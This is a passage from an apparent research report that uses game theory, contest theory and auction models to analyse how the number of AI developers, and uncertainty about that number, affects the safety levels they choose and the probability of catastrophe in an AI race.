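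In Polborn's model, a developer gains less from a small increase in recklessness when it has more rivals. The evolutionary model doesn't allow small increases, and a single unsafe developer beats any number of safe ones. The models thus differ on how much a developer can gain by being slightly less careful than its rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied this question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck to Armstrong's model for two states. Like Polborn, they found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide it.

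### What a new rival brings

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to be first in which having more firms is more dangerous. They hold the industry's total resources fixed, so more firms means smaller firms. Each firm splits its resources between speed and safety, and in a more fragmented industry each devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

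They also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an interview with UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda said that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

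The effect of more resources for every firm on safety also reverses at the critical number of firms. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the danger. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

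By contrast, each new developer in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, brings its own computing power. The model covers the transition from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research time to catch up.

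Gan works out how much danger an extra month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. If one rule binds everyone, the answer is r, the rate at which developers discount later rewards, set at 0.25% a month. For developers in a race, it is

nr + κ(n − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The discount rate counts n times because a developer that slows down alone reduces only its own part of the danger. The rest of the formula measures the cost of giving rivals a better chance at the prize. With three developers, nr is 0.75% and the contest adds 7.5%. A month's delay must therefore remove 33 times as much danger as it would under a common rule.

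| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Length of transition | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 95% is a ceiling, because Gan reserves the remaining 5% of compute for safety research.

To measure the effect of the contest, Gan imagines that the prize goes to a random developer regardless of speed. With three developers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved by the common rule. But this share depends on which change comes first. If each developer first has to take into account all the danger its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share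 across the two orders is 65%. It falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

These percentages illustrate a scenario and are not measurements of the real industry. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to the value that produces this spending. The calculation can therefore show that the model's other incentives are too weak to explain such a fast race, but it can't show that developers would actually race that fast.

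The effect of adding developers also depends on how much danger each one is assumed to add. For the results in the table, Gan holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given pace, so each developer's share shrinks as the field grows. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three developers, and a larger field may make each one more careful. Total risk still rises as the number grows from one to five, because more developers are creating it.

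The number of rivals also affects how they respond when one developer slows down. UChicago News reports that in Bueno de Mesquita's model, competitors slow down too if the commitment to slow down is convincing. In Gan's model, with n developers, the others match a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times what each developer has at stake apart from it. This always holds for two developers, but the prize must be worth more than three times that stake with three developers and more than eight times with four. Otherwise the others hold their pace or speed up.

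Competition can also make developers wait. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms sometimes delay releasing AI to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. The other models don't include this reason to wait.

### The number everyone knows

All the models of larger fields assume that each developer knows how many are racing. This holds even in Armstrong's no-information case. The evolutionary model picks the participants in each race at random, but always picks the same number. Experiments have used a similar design. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, language models play an AI race without being told how long it will last, but the number of companies is fixed.

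The assumption that developers know how many rivals they have can matter a great deal. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the no-information formula gives a safety level of 0.5 for four developers and 0.17 for twelve. Four is Lambert's count of closed-model providers, and twelve comes from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that could not tell which count was right would not know which safety level to choose.

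## Do competitors push harder when they do not know how many rivals they have?

Economists modelled contests with an unknown number of players before Armstrong and colleagues modelled the AI race. In the most common of these models, uncertainty about the number of players lowers their total effort, although each player may still try harder than it would if it knew how many rivals it had. In some other models, this uncertainty raises total effort. An AI developer's effort would mostly consist of computing power and researchers' time, and using more of either would not necessarily make its AI less safe.

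### Two models of an unknown field

The simplest model with an uncertain number of players uses a fixed pool of n potential players, each of which takes part independently with probability p. Everyone knows n and p, but those who take part do not know who else is taking part. A pool of ten with p = 0.3 produces three players on average and never more than ten. This model suits a race among well-known companies, each of which may or may not have a serious project.

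Nobody can list all the people who might found an AI company or all the governments that might start a secret project. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, defined a class of games that needs no such list. In a Poisson game, the number of players follows a Poisson distribution with a mean, λ, that everyone knows. The probability of exactly k players is

e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

If the average number of players, λ, is 3, there are no players 5% of the time, exactly three 22% of the time, and seven or more 3.4% of the time. A large pool of n potential players, each with a small chance p of taking part, behaves almost like a Poisson game with λ = np.

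### Being in the race is evidence

In *Random-Player Games*, Milchtaich gives an extreme example of what players can learn from the fact that they are playing. A game has either one player or a million, with equal probability. An outsider should put the chance of the large game at 50%, but a player should be almost certain of being in the large game, because it has a million players and the small game has only one.

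The general rule is to multiply the probability of each field size by the size itself, then divide by the average size so that the probabilities add up to 1. If N is the number of players and E[N] is its average,

P(N = k, given that one is playing) = k × P(N = k) / E[N].

Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, derive the rule from a pool of n potential players. If k of them play and all are equally likely to be picked, each has a k/n chance of playing. Any given player is therefore more likely to be included when the field is large.

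Suppose a race has two developers with probability 0.8 and eight with probability 0.2, for an average of 3.2. Out of ten such races, about eight would have two developers each, for a total of 16, and about two would have eight each, also for a total of 16. A developer in one of these races is therefore equally likely to have one rival or seven. On average it expects four rivals, more than the 2.2 found by subtracting one from the average number of developers.

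How far apart these numbers are depends on how uncertain the size of the field is. Rearranging the rule, a step added here, gives a player's expected number of rivals:

E[N] − 1 + Var(N)/E[N],

where Var(N), the variance, is the average squared distance between N and its mean. If the number of players is known, the variance is zero and a player has E[N] − 1 rivals. In the pool of ten with p = 0.3, it expects 2.7. In a Poisson game the variance equals the mean, so a player expects exactly λ rivals.

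The match in a Poisson game goes beyond averages. Putting the Poisson formula into the rule gives the probability of k players as

k × e^(−λ) λᵏ / (k! λ) = e^(−λ) λᵏ⁻¹ / (k − 1)!,

which is the original probability of k − 1 players. A player therefore believes the same about its rivals as an outsider believes about all the players. Myerson calls this property environmental equivalence. A player's presence is still evidence of a larger field, but it raises the expected number of players by exactly one, the player itself. As Milchtaich explains, no other distribution has this property.

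This result holds only if players know λ, the average number of developers. Suppose an outsider thinks λ is equally likely to be 4 or 12, the two counts compared earlier, and so expects eight developers. A developer in the race should put the chance that λ is 12 at 75%, and should therefore expect ten rivals (0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 4).

Real developers should not always adjust their beliefs in this way. The rule assumes that a developer could have been left out of the race, and that it was more likely to be included if the field was large. Google DeepMind would presumably be racing whether it had three rivals or thirty, so it can infer little from its own participation. A start-up that entered because training had become cheap has more reason to think that others have entered too.

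### Types instead of names

A game between two known companies may have one equilibrium in which the first presses ahead while the second gives up, and another in which they swap roles. Neither equilibrium is possible between identical players in a Poisson game. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026), in *Group size as selection device*, explain that players know which types the others might be, but not which individuals are present. Nobody has any basis for expecting two players of the same type to behave differently. A strategy therefore has to specify what each type does, although this can include choosing at random.

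Types can be as detailed as the situation requires. A model of the AI race could distinguish developers by country, computing power or willingness to take risks. Myerson showed that splitting a type in two leaves the equilibria unchanged if the distinction doesn't affect anyone's payoffs.

A Poisson population also splits into independent groups. If there are six developers on average and each has a one-in-three chance of being reckless, the number of reckless developers is Poisson with a mean of 2, and the number of careful ones is Poisson with a mean of 4. The chance that there are no reckless developers is e^(−2), or about 14%, however many careful ones are found. If everyone knew there were exactly six developers, finding five careful ones would mean there was at most one reckless one.

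Once each type has a strategy, the number of players who choose one action is also independent of the number who choose another. This independence makes the mathematics much simpler, because a player can work out its chance of facing a reckless rival without considering how many careful ones there are. Independence is less realistic if something like a fall in chip prices brings in both careful and reckless developers at the same time.

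Even slight doubt about λ can change how players behave. De Sinopoli and colleagues consider people deciding whether to join an online platform. Joining is worth 1 if anyone else joins and 0 otherwise, while staying out is worth 0.6. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest choose strategically. If everyone knows λ and it lies between about 1.07 and 6.41, there is an equilibrium in which all the strategic people join and another in which they all stay out. But if each person has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of λ, only one equilibrium remains, and the strategic people join when λ is above about 2. The other equilibria are ruled out because a person with a middling estimate has to consider that others may have higher or lower ones.

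### How much each player spends

In a lottery contest, a player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort, as in a raffle where each ticket costs the same. The prize is worth V. Consider a player that spends x against K rivals, each of whom spends y. It does not know K, so its expected payoff is

V × E[x/(x + Ky)] − x.

The player should keep spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when

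V × E[Ky/(x + Ky)²] = 1.

All players are alike, so in the symmetric equilibrium x equals y. Substituting and solving for x gives

x = V × E[K/(K + 1)²].

A player who knows it has no rivals needs to spend nothing, while one who knows it has rivals spends 0.25V against one, 0.22V against two and 0.16V against four. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) point out in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* that a player who is uncertain of the number spends a weighted average of these amounts. The weights are the probabilities the player assigns to each number of rivals, given that it is in the contest itself.

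To find the expected total, multiply each player's effort by the average number of players. A field of k players has k − 1 rivals for each, so K/(K + 1)² becomes (k − 1)/k². The player's belief in a field of that size is k × P(N = k)/E[N]. The average E[N] cancels, which leaves

expected total effort = V × E[(N − 1)/N] = V(1 − E[1/N]),

provided that there is always at least one player.

Myerson and Wärneryd (2006), in *Population uncertainty in contests*, proved that under this condition total effort is strictly lower when the number of players is uncertain than when it is known and equal to the same average. For the lottery contest, the proof takes one more step. The curve 1/N bends upwards, so the average of 1/N is greater than 1 divided by the average of N whenever N can vary. Therefore

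V(1 − E[1/N]) < V(1 − 1/E[N]).

In the race with two or eight developers, E[1/N] is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.425. Total effort is 0.575V, compared with 0.6875V for a hypothetical benchmark with a known field of 3.2 developers. Uncertainty therefore reduces total effort by about 16%. Players in a large field compete less intensely for each share of the prize, so the occasional large field adds less effort than the more frequent small fields take away.

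Rent-seeking means spending money to win privileges such as monopolies or favourable laws. Studies of actual rent-seeking find much less spending than other theories predict. Myerson and Wärneryd suggest that uncertainty about the number of rivals may help to explain the gap.

### The view from outside and from inside

In the race with two or eight developers, each developer is equally likely to have one rival or seven, so it spends the average of 0.25V and 0.109V, about 0.18V. If it knew it had four rivals, the number it expects, it would spend 0.16V, so by this comparison uncertainty makes it spend more.

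Both calculations describe the same behaviour, since 3.2 developers spending 0.18V each spend about 0.575V in total. They differ in what stays fixed when the uncertainty is removed. Someone estimating the industry's total spending would hold the average number of developers fixed at 3.2, so each has 2.2 rivals and spends 0.215V. A developer whose information about rivals becomes vaguer, but who still expects the same number of them, would hold that number fixed at four.

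Uncertainty about the number of rivals does not always raise effort when the expected number stays fixed. In a lottery contest, it raises effort if a player is sure to have at least two rivals, because the curve K/(K + 1)², where K is the number of rivals, bends upwards from K = 2. The table compares effort in a Poisson game with effort in contests of known size. The figures are this report's own calculations, given as shares of the prize.

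| λ | Each player, Poisson game | Each player, if exactly λ are playing | Each player, if it has exactly λ rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Players in the Poisson game always spend less than they would in a known field of λ players. For λ = 3, total effort falls from 0.67V to 0.54V. Kahana and Klunover (2015) proved in *A note on Poisson contests* that uncertainty lowers total effort whenever there are at least two players on average and returns to effort do not increase. But compared with facing exactly λ rivals (a field of λ + 1), players spend less when λ is 2 or 3 and more when it is 4 or above. The difference is small by the time λ reaches 10, because a Poisson number varies less relative to its mean as the mean grows.

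The condition that there be at least two players on average matters, because uncertainty can raise total effort when the average is lower. A player who knows it has no rivals makes no effort, but a Poisson contest with a mean of 1 player has a total effort of about 0.15V, because any player may have rivals. Each player still exerts less than the 0.25V it would exert against exactly one known rival.

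Developers may also compete in alliances, such as a state with its domestic companies. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Contests between groups of unknown size*, found that uncertainty about group sizes again lowers total spending, provided the groups are alike on average. The reduction grows with the variance in the groups' relative strength.

### When a player may be alone

In a lottery contest with a known number of players, adding another always makes each spend less once there are at least two. But when the players come from a fixed pool of potential players, a larger pool can make each spend more. The next table shows why, using the text's own calculations for pools of five and ten, again as shares of the prize.

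| Chance that each takes part | Each player, pool of 5 | Each player, pool of 10 | Total, pool of 5 | Total, pool of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.084 | 0.145 | 0.042 | 0.145 |
| 25% | 0.162 | 0.192 | 0.202 | 0.480 |
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.154 | 0.507 | 0.770 |
| 100% | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

In the pool of five, where each potential player has a 10% chance of taking part, a participant is alone 66% of the time and has little reason to spend. Doubling the pool makes a rival more likely, so a participant spends more. When most potential players take part, a participant almost certainly has rivals already, and additional ones only reduce its chance of winning.

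Lim and Matros (2009) proved in *Contests with a stochastic number of players* that, with more than two potential players, individual effort rises to a single peak and then falls as each player becomes more likely to take part. Total effort keeps rising with both that probability and the number of potential players. A newly discovered group of potential rivals could therefore make an AI developer spend more or less, depending on whether it had thought it was probably alone.

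Lim and Matros also showed that players can spend more in total than the prize is worth. In the pool of ten, where each player has a 25% chance of taking part, each participant spends 0.192V. In about 2% of contests, six or more players take part, and their total spending is at least 1.15V. In the same equilibrium with a known number of players, N, total spending is V(1 − 1/N), which is always less than V.

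These calculations assume that players care only about their average winnings. A player that dislikes risk might put in less effort, because the effort is certain to be used up but gives it only a chance of winning. Or it might put in more effort to protect a prize it already expects to win. Which motive is stronger depends partly on how many of the potential players are likely to take part.

### The shape of luck

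The lottery contest assumes a specific relationship between effort and luck. Ryvkin and Drugov study a tournament in which each player's output is its effort plus a random amount of luck, and the highest output wins. A little more effort changes the result only if the player would otherwise have narrowly lost to the rival with the highest output. The incentive to try harder therefore depends on how likely a narrow loss is, which depends on the distribution of luck.

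If every amount of luck within some range is equally likely, near misses are as common against twenty rivals as against one. Each player's effort then depends only on its chance of having at least one rival. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the same about capability.

With other distributions of luck, adding players can raise individual effort, lower it, or raise it and then lower it. Total effort can also fall if luck has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme luck is not very rare. In a large field, somebody has then probably been so lucky that nobody else could catch up by working slightly harder. Ryvkin and Drugov note that the values and financial returns of inventions tend to be heavy-tailed, because innovation involves many failures and a few large breakthroughs.

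Heavy-tailed luck can also reverse the effect of uncertainty. In the race with two or eight developers, suppose that the cost of effort rises with its square and that the chance of exceeding a given amount of luck halves whenever that amount doubles. With a known number of players, N, total effort is then proportional to 1/(N + 1). Averaged over the two possible numbers of players, that is 0.289, compared with 0.238 for a known 3.2 players. Uncertainty therefore raises total effort by 21%, compared with a 16% reduction in the lottery contest. If luck is instead spread evenly over a range, uncertainty does not change total effort. These results are this report's own calculations from the published model, and they apply when there are always at least two players and luck varies enough for the model's equilibrium to exist.

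Whether uncertainty about the number of rivals makes developers push harder therefore depends on how AI progress happens. A heavy-tailed spread of luck seems closer to a race decided by rare breakthroughs. An even or bell-shaped spread may better describe a race in which developers steadily enlarge and refine similar systems. A developer could be in both kinds of race at different times.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that the distribution of luck affects how contestants respond to more rivals. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* reports an experiment that varied both the distribution of luck and the number of contestants. In the theory it tested, individual effort increases with the number of contestants if good luck is common, and decreases if it is uncommon. According to Ryvkin and Drugov, participants broadly followed this pattern. But none of the three distributions had a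 heavy tail, and total effort rose with the number of contestants in all three, so the experiment did not test the conditions under which total effort should fall in theory.

### Betting on an empty market

Contests have one winner, but firms in a market can all earn something. In Cournot competition, a standard model of such markets, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2022) adds uncertainty about the number of firms. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, or zero if Q is more than 1. In the main version, production costs nothing.

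Uncertainty about the number of rivals has two opposing effects on how much a firm produces. A firm in the market has reason to expect more rivals, which encourages it to produce less. But the price cannot fall below zero, so the firm earns nothing whether the market is slightly or badly overcrowded. It can therefore ignore those cases and choose its output for the cases where it has few rivals, which encourages it to produce more.

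The balance between these forces changes quickly as the expected number of firms increases. In a simpler version, the pool of potential firms is fixed and each is active half the time. Where the table gives two amounts, there are two equilibria.

| Potential firms | Expected active firms | Output per firm, number known | Output per firm, number uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
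| 4 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.304 or 0.364 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.227 or 0.271 |

In the higher equilibrium with four potential firms, each active firm produces 4/11, so if three are active they produce 12/11 in total and the price is zero. Each firm therefore ignores the possibility of having two or three rivals and chooses the output that would be best if it knew it had at most one.

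The result is similar in the Poisson version. When the expected number of firms is three or more, each firm produces more in every equilibrium than it would if the number were known. When the expected number is very large, firms produce between two and four times as much. Production costs weaken this result. For any given expected number of firms, firms still overproduce if the cost is small enough. But if the cost stays fixed while the expected number grows, output approaches what it would be with a known number.

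Whether AI developers would behave this way depends on how much money they would lose in a crowded market. Training a large model is expensive whether or not anyone buys access to it, so a developer that spent its own money could lose heavily by betting that it has few rivals. A developer whose investors bore most of the loss would be more like the firms in the theoretical model.

### What people do in the laboratory

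People in contest experiments usually spend more than the equilibrium prediction. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed these experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found median overspending of 72%. Possible explanations include mistakes, misjudged probabilities, concern about how others do and enjoyment of winning. In most of these contests, players knew how many rivals they had.

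In *Contests with group size uncertainty*, Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2016; journal version 2017) tested how much people invest in a lottery contest when they do not know how many others are active. Each person in a fixed pool of potential players had an independent chance of taking part. The study used a low and a high value for both the pool size and the chance of taking part, which made four versions of the contest.

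The results largely supported the theory's predictions of how much people would spend and how spending would change between versions. Participants did not overspend when they had a substantial chance of being alone. They spent far more than predicted only when the pool was large and each member was likely to take part, so that almost nobody was alone. Boosey and colleagues could explain the pattern with a model in which people enjoy winning and distort probabilities.

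The number of players was uncertain in all four versions, so uncertainty alone cannot explain the restraint. The possibility of having no rivals seems to matter more. Boosey and colleagues later ran another experiment in which people chose whether to enter. In its two versions with a hidden number of entrants, 108 students at Florida State University played in fixed groups of six. In each round they could compete for 120 points or take a sure payment, which was 6 points in one version and 48 in the other. Those who entered chose how much of a 120-point endowment to invest and never learned how many others had entered.

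| Payment for staying out | Entry, predicted | Entry, observed | Investment, predicted | Investment, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 77% | 48% | 19.94 | 44.56 |
| 48 points | 23% | 36% | 20.50 | 28.94 |

The observed figures come from the last 15 of the 40 rounds in the main analysis, when participants had plenty of experience. They invested 123% more than predicted when the alternative paid little and 41% more when it paid well. They overspent significantly in both versions, unlike in the earlier experiment.

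Some of this gap arises because participants entered less often than theory predicted. With the observed entry rates, the equilibrium formula gives investments of 23.7 and 23.5 points, by the text's calculation. Participants with the low alternative still invested 88% more than that, and those with the high alternative 23% more. Participants with the low alternative, who were less likely to be alone, therefore invested about 50% more than those with the high alternative, although theory predicts almost equal investment at these entry rates.

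The chance of being alone was about 4% with the low alternative and 11% with the high one, by the text's calculation. That difference may be too small to explain all of the change in spending. The students were poor at guessing how many others would enter, so their own estimates of the chance of being alone may have been quite different from these figures. They also chose whether to compete, and people who turn down 48 points may differ from people who turn down 6.

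## Do developers take fewer precautions when they do not know how many rivals they have?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, but notes that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. No published model seems to show how an unknown number of rivals affects safety, but the model by Armstrong and colleagues needs only small changes to cover this case. Unless a source is named, the results in this section are this report's own calculations from that model. They suggest that not knowing the number of rivals can make developers more careful, mainly because each developer might have no rivals.

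### The safety formula with an unknown number of rivals

As before, s is a developer's safety level, μ is the capability weight, and e is the developer's enmity. Suppose first that developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and let K be the number of rivals a developer has, which it also doesn't know.

Lowering safety by a small amount ε still raises a developer's chance of winning by about ε/μ, but only if it has at least one rival, since a developer with no rivals wins anyway. The expected gain is therefore P(K ≥ 1) × εes/μ. A developer wins 1/(K + 1) of the time against K rivals, so the expected cost, in added danger, is ε × E[1/(K + 1)]. Setting the two equal gives

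s = μ × E[1/(K + 1)] / (e × P(K ≥ 1)),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

When K follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, E[1/(K + 1)] is (1 − e^(−λ))/λ and P(K ≥ 1) is 1 − e^(−λ). (In expressions like e^(−λ), e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) The two brackets cancel, leaving

s = μ/(eλ).

A developer that knew it had exactly λ rivals would choose a safety level of μ/(e(λ + 1)), lower than if it were uncertain about the number. With λ = 2, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, it would choose 0.5 if it knew it had two rivals and 0.75 if it were uncertain.

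An outsider expects λ developers in total, not λ rivals, and so might compare the uncertain field with a known field of λ developers. A known field of exactly two developers would also choose a safety level of 0.75. Uncertainty therefore makes developers more careful if their expected number of rivals stays the same, but doesn't change safety if the average size of the field stays the same.

For other distributions, the size-weighting rule from the previous section turns the formula into

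s = μ × P(N ≥ 1) / (e × (E[N] − P(N = 1))),

where N is the total number of developers. If there are always at least two, this is simply μ/(e × E[N]), so only the average matters. The formula also settles what a developer should do if it cannot tell whether four or twelve developers are racing. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the known counts gave safety levels of 0.5 and 0.17. If an outsider thinks the two counts equally likely, developers choose 0.25, the same as in a known field of eight. If the developers themselves consider the counts equally likely, perhaps because they would have entered whatever the size of the field, they choose 0.33.

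### Why a chance of few rivals encourages care

In the example with λ = 2, two effects raise safety from 0.5 to 0.75. A developer with exactly two rivals wins a third of the time. With a Poisson number of rivals, it wins 43% of the time, because having one rival or none raises its odds more than having three or more lowers them. It therefore has more to lose from a dangerous AI, which alone would raise safety to 0.65. The rest of the increase comes from the 14% chance that the developer has no rivals, in which case it gains nothing by cutting corners.

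But a developer with no rivals does not know it is alone, so it still chooses 0.75 and runs a 25% risk of disaster for no benefit. An outside observer would expect exactly one developer 27% of the time, two or more 59% and none 14%. Races with a single developer account for nearly a third of the 22% overall probability of disaster.

### The bet on being alone

The formula fails when capability matters little. With λ = 2 and e = 1 as before, but μ lowered to 0.5, it gives a safety level of 0.25. A developer that follows it wins 43% of the time and succeeds in a quarter of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.108.

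Suppose one developer chooses complete safety instead. This lowers its score by 0.75 points, more than any advantage in capability could make up, so it loses to any rival. But with probability e^(−2), or 0.135, it has no rivals, in which case it wins and its AI is certain to be safe. Its expected payoff is 0.135, so it does better by betting that it has no rivals. For these values of λ and e, this bet does better than the formula whenever μ is below about 0.63.

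But the developers cannot all make this bet in equilibrium, because if everyone chose complete safety, any one of them could greatly improve its odds of winning by being very slightly less careful. So no single safety level is an equilibrium, and identical developers have to choose their safety levels at random from a range.

Economists have solved a very similar problem about prices. *Bertrand Competition Under Uncertainty* (Janssen and Rasmusen, 1998) describes a carpenter who is asked for a quote and doesn't know whether the homeowner has asked other carpenters too. If the homeowner has, the lowest quote gets the job. If not, the carpenter can charge as much as the homeowner is willing to pay. In equilibrium, each carpenter picks a price at random from a range that goes up to the price a monopolist would charge.

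*Poisson Price Dispersion* (Halevy and Milchtaich, 2005) solves the case in which the number of sellers is Poisson with mean λ. With a single buyer, sellers charge between e^(−λ) and 1 times the most the buyer would pay, and lower prices are more common than higher ones. No seller charges less than this range because each has an e^(−λ) chance of having no rivals, so it could earn the lowest price in the range on average by charging the buyer's maximum.

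This becomes the AI race with e = 1 and μ close to 0 if "price" is replaced with "safety level". The lowest price makes the sale, just as the lowest safety level wins the race, and a price or safety level is worth something only to the winner. With λ = 2, developers choose safety levels between 0.135 and 1, with an average of 0.43. The probability of disaster equals the probability that at least two developers are racing, which is 59%.

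The race is still dangerous when developers might have no rivals, but less so than in the original model, because that chance is enough to make them take some precautions. In the original model, Armstrong and colleagues found that developers take no precautions when μ is close to 0, which makes disaster certain.

Not knowing how many competitors there are can cause further complications when the competitors are also unsure about something that affects them all. *Bidding in Common Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (2023) studies auctions in which the item has the same unknown value for everyone. Winning with a low bid can be good news in these auctions, because it suggests that there were few competitors. Some bidders then cluster on the same low bids, and if bidders expect many competitors and can bid any amount, there is no equilibrium. AI developers might all be unsure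 how hard powerful AI is to build. The formulas in this section leave that out, since they assume that each developer's capability is independent of the others'.

### When the weakest are the most careful

Now suppose that each developer knows its own capability, x, but not how many rivals it has or how capable they are. Let e be 1 and μ be less than λ. As in the original model, the most capable developer wins. The number of rivals more capable than x is Poisson with a mean of λ(1 − x/μ), so the chance of winning is

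G(x) = exp(−λ(1 − x/μ)).

A developer that lowers its safety by ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above its own, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety changes with capability. Its chance of winning rises by (λ/μ)G(x) times that amount, and each extra win is worth s(x). The cost is εG(x), the added danger in races it would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost and simplifying gives

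s′(x) = 1 − (λ/μ)s(x).

The solution also requires a starting value. A developer with a capability of 0 wins only if it is alone, and then it wins however careful it is. It therefore chooses complete safety, so s(0) = 1 and

s(x) = μ/λ + (1 − μ/λ)exp(−λx/μ).

For lower levels of enmity, eλ replaces λ in the last formula. If μ is at least λ, everyone chooses complete safety.

The table compares these safety levels with those in the original model for two known rivals, again with μ = 1.5 and e = 1.

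| Developer's capability | Exactly two rivals | Two rivals on average, possibly none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The weakest developers take the most risks when they know they have rivals, but are the most careful when they might be alone. In that case, most of their wins come from races without rivals, and taking more risks would endanger those wins while adding few others.

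This version of the race is mathematically a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Capability corresponds to the value a bidder places on the item, the score to its bid, and safety to the profit it keeps if it wins. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* credits McAfee and McMillan with introducing such auctions with a random number of bidders in 1987. A bidder who might be alone has a reason to bid very little. *Nonparametric Identification of First-Price Auction with Unobserved Competition* (2019) suggests that in real auctions, a concentration of bids at the very bottom of the range can reveal that bidders were unsure how many others were bidding.

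Knowing one's own capability now makes the race safer. Averaging over the capability of the winner gives a probability of disaster of

(1 − μ/λ) × P(N ≥ 2),

or about 15% in the example. Without that knowledge it is (1 − μ/λ) × P(N ≥ 1), or about 22%. Every developer that knows its capability chooses a safety level above 0.75, the level they would all choose if they did not.

This reverses the ranking in the original model, in which the race is always safest when nobody knows any capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that even when luck helps to decide the winner, the race is at least as safe when states know no capabilities as when each knows only its own. They explain that a state without this knowledge is as likely to be ahead as behind, so it can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But their model has only two states, and each knows that it has a rival.

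Experiments have not yet shown whether weak developers would be more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind took more risks, as the original model would suggest for weak developers. But every participant had an opponent and responded to that opponent's previous choices. To test whether weak developers would bet on having no rivals, an experiment would have to leave some participants without an opponent and not tell them.

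### One certain rival changes the answer

The leading AI companies know about one another, so none can reasonably think it is the only developer. Suppose each developer knows of one rival and expects one more on average, so that it still expects two in total, and the number of extra rivals follows a Poisson distribution. If developers know nobody's capability, not even their own, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.55, only slightly above the 0.5 they would choose if they knew they had exactly two rivals. If they know their own capability, the weakest take no precautions, just as in the original model.

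The next table gives the probability of disaster in each case, with μ = 1.5 and e = 1. It leaves out cases where nobody is racing, so the figures in the last row are a little higher than the 22% and 15% above.

| Number of rivals | Developers know no capabilities | Developers know only their own |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 50% | 63% |
| One for certain, one more on average | 45% | 58% |
| Two on average, possibly none | 25% | 17% |

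When a developer is certain that it has one rival, private knowledge of capability again makes the race more dangerous. The reversal therefore depends on the chance that a developer has no rivals. Uncertainty about whether there are two rivals or five would not produce it.

A developer could still be alone in a narrower sense. A company might know of several competitors but doubt that any is pursuing the same approach, or that any is close enough to matter. The leaders of a secret government programme might know of no comparable programme abroad. Both developers have more reason to bet on being alone than a company that competes with well-known rivals every day.

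Developers in the same race may also have different information about its size. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions* points out that members of a bidding ring (bidders who secretly cooperate) know that at least the other members exist, while an isolated bidder lacks this information. Similarly, a developer that regularly meets its competitors could be less careful than an equally capable one that has never met any. The calculations here assume that all developers have the same beliefs about the field, so they don't cover this case.

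### Overestimating the field

So far, developers have known the average number of rivals even when they did not know the actual number. Suppose the true average is two but everyone believes it is four. With μ = 1.5, e = 1 and no knowledge of capability, safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the probability of disaster rises from 22% to 54%. If developers know their own capability, the probability of disaster rises from 15% to 47%.

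Much of the damage occurs because all the developers make the same mistake. If only one developer believed that the average was four, and it knew that any rivals would choose a safety level of 0.75, it would lower its own to about 0.57. When they all believe it, each developer also expects its rivals to choose lower safety levels, so it lowers its own further.

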